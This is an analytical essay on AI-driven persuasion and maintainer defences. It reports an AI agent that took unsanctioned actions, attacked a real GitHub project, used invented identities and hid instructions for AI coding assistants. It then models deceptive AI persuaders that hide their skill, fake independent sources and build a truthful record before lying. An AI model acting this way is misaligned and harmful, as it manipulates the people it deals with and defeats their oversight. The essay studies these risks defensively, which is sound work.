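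Follow-up research has concentrated on the agents. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the serious run, it began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios for testing whether a model will attack outsiders. These figures give some indication of how often a maintainer might face such an agent, but they don't measure how often she would approve its code.

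Testing maintainers without their consent would be wrong for the same reason the Reddit experiment was. In 2021 a Linux kernel maintainer banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would catch them. In a fairer test, researchers would ask projects to agree in advance to receive some flawed but harmless changes at unannounced times. They could randomly give some of these changes invented supporters, then record whether maintainers approved each change and how long they took to decide.

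### Rules against too many contributions

Projects had begun changing their rules well before July 2026, mostly because AI had made contributions easy to produce while humans still had to review them. A volunteer who has five hours a week and spends half an hour on each request can handle ten a week. If AI tools raise the number she receives from eight to 15, her backlog grows by five a week. After ten weeks, a new request waits five weeks for an answer, even if she trusts everyone who writes to her.

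Rules that limit volume shorten maintainers' queues by discouraging requests or letting maintainers close them without a full review. In January 2026 the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, announced it would stop paying cash rewards for security reports after a flood of worthless ones, many apparently written by AI. The same month the project behind LLVM, a collection of tools for building programming languages, adopted a policy requiring contributors to read and be able to explain any AI-written code they submit. It also barred agents from acting in the project without a human's approval. In February GitHub began letting projects limit pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off.

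Disclosure rules also help maintainers decide how much time to spend on a submission. The terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI help in August 2025. That October, the Linux distribution Fedora adopted a policy that asks contributors to disclose significant use of AI and makes them responsible for the result. But these rules depend on honest contributors, and an agent posing as a German engineer is unlikely to disclose truthfully. Even truthful disclosure, like that required by Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't reveal what the contributor wants.

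### Rules against manipulation

Limits on newcomers do more against false identities, though projects often introduced them to handle the volume of contributions. In February 2026 Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch, a system that lets newcomers contribute only after someone the project already trusts vouches for them. The second account in the July incident couldn't have vouched for the first, because the project would have trusted neither. But Jia Tan would probably have found a sponsor after a few useful changes. The rule also delays honest beginners who don't know anyone in the project, as Demir presumably didn't when he was looking for a project to improve.

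Extra reviewers offer more protection against a contributor who has won one maintainer's trust. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the July incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second review slows every change, including honest ones, and helps only if the reviewers are independent. An attacker who has become a maintainer, as Jia Tan did, can supply one of the two approvals.

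Many projects also have nobody to provide the second review. Collin was struggling to find time for the first, and the accounts that pressed him to accept help exploited that. A lone maintainer can still make it a rule not to merge code she hasn't had time to check, however much people plead with her or praise her, but honest bug fixes will then take longer too.

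## Whether a stronger persuader should be believed less

An AI agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, and its replies made Demir, the student who had spotted the attempt, doubt his own warning. If he had known that the agent could defend harmful code as convincingly as harmless code, its replies shouldn't have troubled him, because they would have been much the same whether or not the code was harmful.

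Greater persuasive skill may make an AI less persuasive. If an AI can make any claim convincing, the fact that a claim sounds convincing gives a careful listener no reason to believe it. People might therefore take longer to agree with a superhuman persuader than with a merely good one. This argument assumes that listeners know how skilled the AI is and draw the right conclusion. Some writers on AI think a capable AI could keep both conditions from holding.

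### When being convinced stops being evidence

Suppose a developer's AI asks a landowner for the right to run a cable under her field. Before hearing its case, she thinks the offer is as likely to be bad for her as good. The AI can make a convincing case for 80% of good offers and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 good offers and 100 bad ones, she would find 80 good ones and 20 bad ones convincing, so an offer that convinces her has an 80% chance of being good.

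If a more skilled AI convinces someone of 98% of good offers and 95% of bad ones, then out of 100 of each, she would find 98 good offers and 95 bad ones convincing. The chance that a convincing offer is good is therefore 98 in 193, or 0.51. The more skilled AI argues better for every kind of offer, but being convinced by it gives her almost no evidence about whether to sign.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule, which multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of how often good offers convince her to how often bad ones do. This ratio is 4 for the first AI and about 1.03 for the second. Greater skill lowers her belief only if it lowers this ratio. An AI that convinced people of 98% of good offers but still only 20% of bad ones would raise her belief to 0.83. She should trust an AI more if it has become better only at explaining true things.

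However, bad offers may catch up. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that an AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. Suppose each draft has an 80% chance of working for a good offer and a 20% chance for a bad one, and the AI can tell in advance which drafts will work. With five independent drafts, it convinces people of nearly all good offers and 67% of bad ones, and the landowner's belief falls to 0.60. With 14 drafts, it convinces them of 96% of bad offers, and her belief falls to 0.51. Good offers already succeed almost every time, so extra skill mostly helps bad ones. Real drafts for a bad offer would share some of its weaknesses, so its success rate would rise more slowly.

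Training could have the same effect. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI and report their opinions afterwards. A developer who rewarded the AI for changing those opinions would reward it equally for true and false claims.

This problem doesn't apply to claims the landowner can check for herself. A wrong total for the rent stays wrong however eloquent the AI is, so she might reasonably believe the AI about the total but give no weight to its promise that the developer will repair her fences.

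### Refusing to follow a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes losing confidence in convincing arguments about ancient history. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Since some of them had to be wrong, he concluded that he couldn't judge such arguments and sided with the professors.

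If someone now brings him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He thinks most people are right to treat strange ideas this way, because otherwise anyone persuasive could talk them into anything. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, though.

Alexander admits that this policy has a drawback. People who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to join a cult or fall for quack medicine, but they are also the people who discover that something everyone believes is false. A landowner who ignored every good argument from an AI would miss good deals as well as avoiding bad ones.

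His refusal is immediate. But he also praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them, which is slow. He and the doctors both distrust plausible arguments, but medicine has institutions that sift the evidence, whereas he estimates that he would have had to spend thirty years learning about the ancient Near East. Whether distrust leads to a quick refusal or a long wait depends partly on how hard it is to find out the truth.

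### Accept, refuse or check

Suppose a good cable deal would earn the landowner £10,000 and a bad one would cost her £20,000. She can sign, refuse, or first pay a lawyer and a surveyor to find out for certain whether the deal is good. If she refuses, she neither gains nor loses money. The table shows the average value to her, in thousands of pounds, of signing and of checking first, once the AI has convinced her.

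| The AI convinces people of | Her belief that the deal is good | Sign now | Check for £4,500 | Check for £6,000 | Check for £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of good offers, 20% of bad | 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 98% of good offers, 95% of bad | 0.51 | −4.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 4.1 |

If checking costs £4,500, she signs the first AI's offer at once and checks the second's. The first offer has a 0.2 chance of losing her £20,000, so avoiding that loss by checking would save her £4,000 on average, which is less than the check costs. Checking the second offer saves her about £9,800 on average.

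Suppose the conversation takes an hour and the check takes three weeks. The landowner signs within the hour when the weaker AI is persuading her, but takes three weeks to decide when the stronger one is, because she checks first. If the check costs £6,000, it isn't worth paying for when she faces the stronger AI. Signing without it would lose her money on average, so she refuses within the hour. Greater skill can therefore lead to a slower decision or a quick refusal, even though the landowner's reasoning is the same.

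The stronger AI could win back the deal by making the check cheaper. If it cuts the cost to £1,000, for example by pointing her to a public record of complaints about similar cables, checking becomes worth £4,100 to her, and she signs if the deal turns out to be good. She would then check the weaker AI's offers too, because a £1,000 check is worth more to her than signing on trust. People check more often when checks are cheap, but this need not slow them down much if each check is quick. Paying her lawyer's bill would lower her costs without shortening the three weeks, so if the AI needs a quick decision, it has to make the check faster as well as cheaper.

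The check also has to be free of the developer's influence. The fraudsters who deceived Arup's employee had themselves set up the video call that reassured him. If the AI's influence led a £1,000 check to pass more than about 41% of bad offers, the landowner would do better to refuse the offer than to use the check.

A financial guarantee can win agreement when argument can't. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion, which works by providing information, from changing people's incentives or making an outcome easier to achieve. Suppose the developer deposits £20,000 with an independent party, which will pay the landowner if the deal turns out badly. She now has nothing to lose by signing, so she agrees immediately even though she can't believe the AI. For this to work, she must be able to trust the guarantee and understand its terms without another three weeks of legal advice.

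So far, the second AI's skill has made its arguments worthless to her without being evidence against the offer. But a developer's choice to use such an AI could be a reason to doubt the offer. If 60% of developers with bad offers hired the AI and only 30% of those with good offers did, learning that this developer had hired it would lower her belief that the offer is good from 0.50 to 0.33 before the conversation. Even a £4,500 check would then not be worth paying for. A developer with a good offer might therefore prefer a less persuasive representative. If every developer used the same AI, she would learn nothing about the offer from its use.

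### How much a rational listener gives away

A listener who reasons perfectly can still give a persuader much of what it wants. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

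Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, so the judge convicts them all. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, but she has no reason to decide differently.

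The judge's beliefs must average to her initial estimate. She puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 for 60% of defendants and at zero for the other 40%, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. A persuader can spread out a rational listener's beliefs to its advantage, but it can't raise their average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the persuader more. Their method therefore limits what any AI, even one with superhuman skill, could achieve with the landowner, if she understands how it persuades people and is right that half of all offers are good. If she couldn't check, the AI could get her to sign at most 75% of offers. If a check costs £4,500, the limit is about 65%. If it costs £1,000, the limit is about 53%, barely more than the half she should sign.

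To reach 65%, the AI would have to convince her of every good offer but only 29% of bad ones. An AI that convinced her of 95% of bad offers would do worse, because she would check every convincing offer and sign only the good ones, which are 49% of the total. So an AI that can win any argument has a reason to hold back when the offer is bad, if she can tell it is doing so.

A persuader's restraint is hard to make visible. A prosecutor can show it because the law requires him to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. Drug companies register the design of a trial before it starts, so they can't quietly change it later. An AI developer could let an outside auditor publish how often its AI had recommended deals that turned out badly. If the AI's goal is to get a signature whatever the offer, and it faces no penalty for what it says, it has every reason to praise good and bad offers alike,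 and the person deciding learns nothing from its praise.

### When the AI can omit facts but not invent them

A suspicious listener is better off when lies are easy to prove and punish. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines persuaders who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. A sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what the persuader wants may then learn everything relevant from just one persuader.

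Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than another. Suppose furnaces cost £600, £700, £800 or £900 a year to run, in equal numbers, and a salesman may keep quiet about the cost. A buyer who hears no figure might guess the average, £750. Salesmen with £600 or £700 furnaces then gain by giving the figure, so silence must mean £800 or £900. That gives a salesman with an £800 furnace a reason to give the figure too, so silence can only mean £900.

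With this kind of scepticism, a decision can be quick. The landowner asks how much noise the cable makes, and if the AI won't give a figure that the developer would be liable for, she assumes the worst. She doesn't need to argue as well as the AI, but she does need to know what to ask. She may have no idea that a buried cable could stop her from planting trees above it, and an AI that knows many more relevant facts than she does can leave that one out without her noticing.

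People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple disclosure game. Those with favourable information revealed it, while those with unfavourable information tended to keep quiet. Many of the people responding to them underestimated how bad the withheld information was, unless they got repeated feedback, which a landowner making a single deal doesn't get.

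### How an AI could avoid suspicion

If the landowner mistakes the stronger, 98-and-95 AI for the weaker, 80-and-20 one, she signs immediately, expecting to gain £4,000, and loses £4,800 on average. An AI might therefore hide its skill, for example by sounding hesitant or conceding small points. Hiding it from a whole district is harder. If half the offers are good, the weaker AI convinces about half the people it talks to, and the stronger one convinces 96.5%. Neighbours who discussed their offers would notice that almost everyone had been convinced. The AI could deliberately fail to convince some people, but it would lose their signatures.

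*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), an essay on an online forum, argues that people are wrong to picture the AI as a salesman. It imagines a politician whose AI wants her to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI once warned her about an infrastructure bill, but she ignored the warning, and emergency repairs cost her state $40 million. Now it tells her that the adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank criticises his record, and constituents write to demand the things he told her to ignore. She never considers that she might be the target of a persuasion campaign.

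All these sources trace back to the same AI. Suppose six sources each double the odds that the claim about the adviser is true. If they are independent and the politician starts from even odds, her odds should rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all six repeat what one AI told them, her odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. She can correctly allow for the AI's skill at persuasion and still believe the lie, because she thinks the other sources reached their views independently. The invented German engineer in the myNetwork case was a crude attempt at the same deception.

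A persuader can also overcome suspicion by building a record of good advice. Suppose someone thinks an assistant has a 60% chance of being honest and reliable, a 30% chance of being careless and right 70% of the time, and a 10% chance of being a patient deceiver that tells the truth until a lie would benefit it greatly. After it has been right 20 times in a row, she can almost rule out carelessness. She now thinks there is an 86% chance that it is honest, but the chance that it is a patient deceiver has also risen, to 14%. More correct answers to low-stakes questions, such as train times, will hardly change these figures, since an honest assistant and a patient deceiver would both give them.

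If this assistant recommended the cable deal, and only a deceiver would recommend a bad one, she would sign without paying £4,500 for a check, because with a 14% chance of losing £20,000, the check would save her only about £2,900 on average. But if a bad deal could cost her £200,000, the check would save her almost £29,000 on average, and she should pay for it despite the assistant's perfect record. A good record therefore justifies faster decisions when the possible loss is small, but it doesn't justify skipping checks when the loss could be very large.

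Building a track record also takes time. Barnes describes assistants that people come to trust on questions they can't check because the answers they could check were right. She gave such an assistant a 30% chance of becoming feasible well before AI that can plan over long periods, though she called her estimates "very made-up numbers". If a developer's AI had to befriend a landowner for six months before mentioning the cable, the whole decision would take half a year, even if signing might take only a minute. An assistant the landowner had already relied on for years could skip that stage, which would make it the fastest persuader.

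### Do people discount skill?

The argument that persuasive skill undermines itself also depends on people giving less weight to what a skilled persuader says. In the forewarning experiments, a speaker's reputation made no difference to how much warned people resisted the appeal, though none of those speakers was known for making false claims sound true.

Reading the UK campaign chatbot's instructions reduced its influence only by half. People who thought its arguments were worthless as evidence should not have changed their views at all. But its claims were mostly accurate, so ignoring them would also have been a mistake. Giving them half the weight may have been about right, whether or not people reasoned their way to that.

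The loan customers who hung up on a disclosed bot discounted it heavily because they thought it was incompetent, which was the wrong reason. Burtell and Woodside expect distrust of new technology to make AI less persuasive, especially if people also distrust the company behind it, but note that some people might trust a machine more than a human. Neither attitude depends on how often the AI can make a bad offer sound good, which is what the landowner needs to know.

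Barnes gives a reason to expect some natural protection. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. Most political canvassing has weak results, which fits this. But this defence evolved against human strangers, and it is weaker against friends and spouses, whose influence Barnes thinks is probably much larger. It would protect the landowner better from a developer's AI that phones once than from a companion she talks to every night.

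She also proposes a demanding test. A person is told that an AI may lie to them and can fake realistic pictures and video, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if the person has about an even chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source for the next few days. Barnes gave this a 15% chance of becoming possible well before long-term planning does. The contests with champion debaters didn't test for such trust. An AI that people trusted this much wouldn't need to change their opinions permanently if it could bring them back before the effect of the last conversation wore off.

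### Competition and rival AIs

*Powerful misaligned AIs* also argues that people who trust their AI will outcompete those who don't, because checking what it tells them slows the distrustful down. With the landowner's figures, this is true only when trust is usually justified. If a check costs £4,500, more than 77.5% of the offers must be good for someone who signs at once to do better than someone who checks. Below that, she loses more on bad deals than she would have spent on checks.

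The essay assumes an AI that is right nearly all the time and lies only when it matters. Firms that trusted it would then have an advantage for years before the first serious betrayal, and by then the cautious firms might have gone out of business. This is a danger for companies competing with one another, but the landowner isn't competing with anyone. If the developer needs her field, it has to wait while she checks. A planning office can't lose its applicants to a faster rival either, though ministers may press it to hurry.

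A rival AI could expose a lie, but hearing both sides doesn't always show a listener who is right. Alexander read both sides on Velikovsky and agreed with whichever he had read last. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests that a politician faced with two AIs accusing each other might be unable to decide, distrust both, or pick one and trust it completely. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between persuaders is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated listener, though it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

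*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that someone may do better to consult one biased expert than two with opposite biases. This could happen, for instance, if each expert leaves the work of investigating to the other.

Rival AIs may help more by checking claims than by debating. Burtell and Woodside suggest that one AI could warn people about another's deceptive claims. If the landowner's own assistant could compare the contract with a thousand others and find the clause about trees, the check might take ten minutes instead of three weeks. But its report would be useful only if the developer's AI couldn't influence it. The two AIs might run on the same model, or the developer might have hidden instructions for the assistant in the contract, as the myNetwork agent hid instructions for AI coding assistants.

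People may also become so afraid of manipulation that they stop listening to other sources. Barnes worries that people will let their own AI filter what they and their children see, until groups with different beliefs can hardly talk to one another. The landowner might then never hear from the developer's AI, because her assistant would reject the call in less than a second. If her assistant favoured the cable, she might sign the same day.
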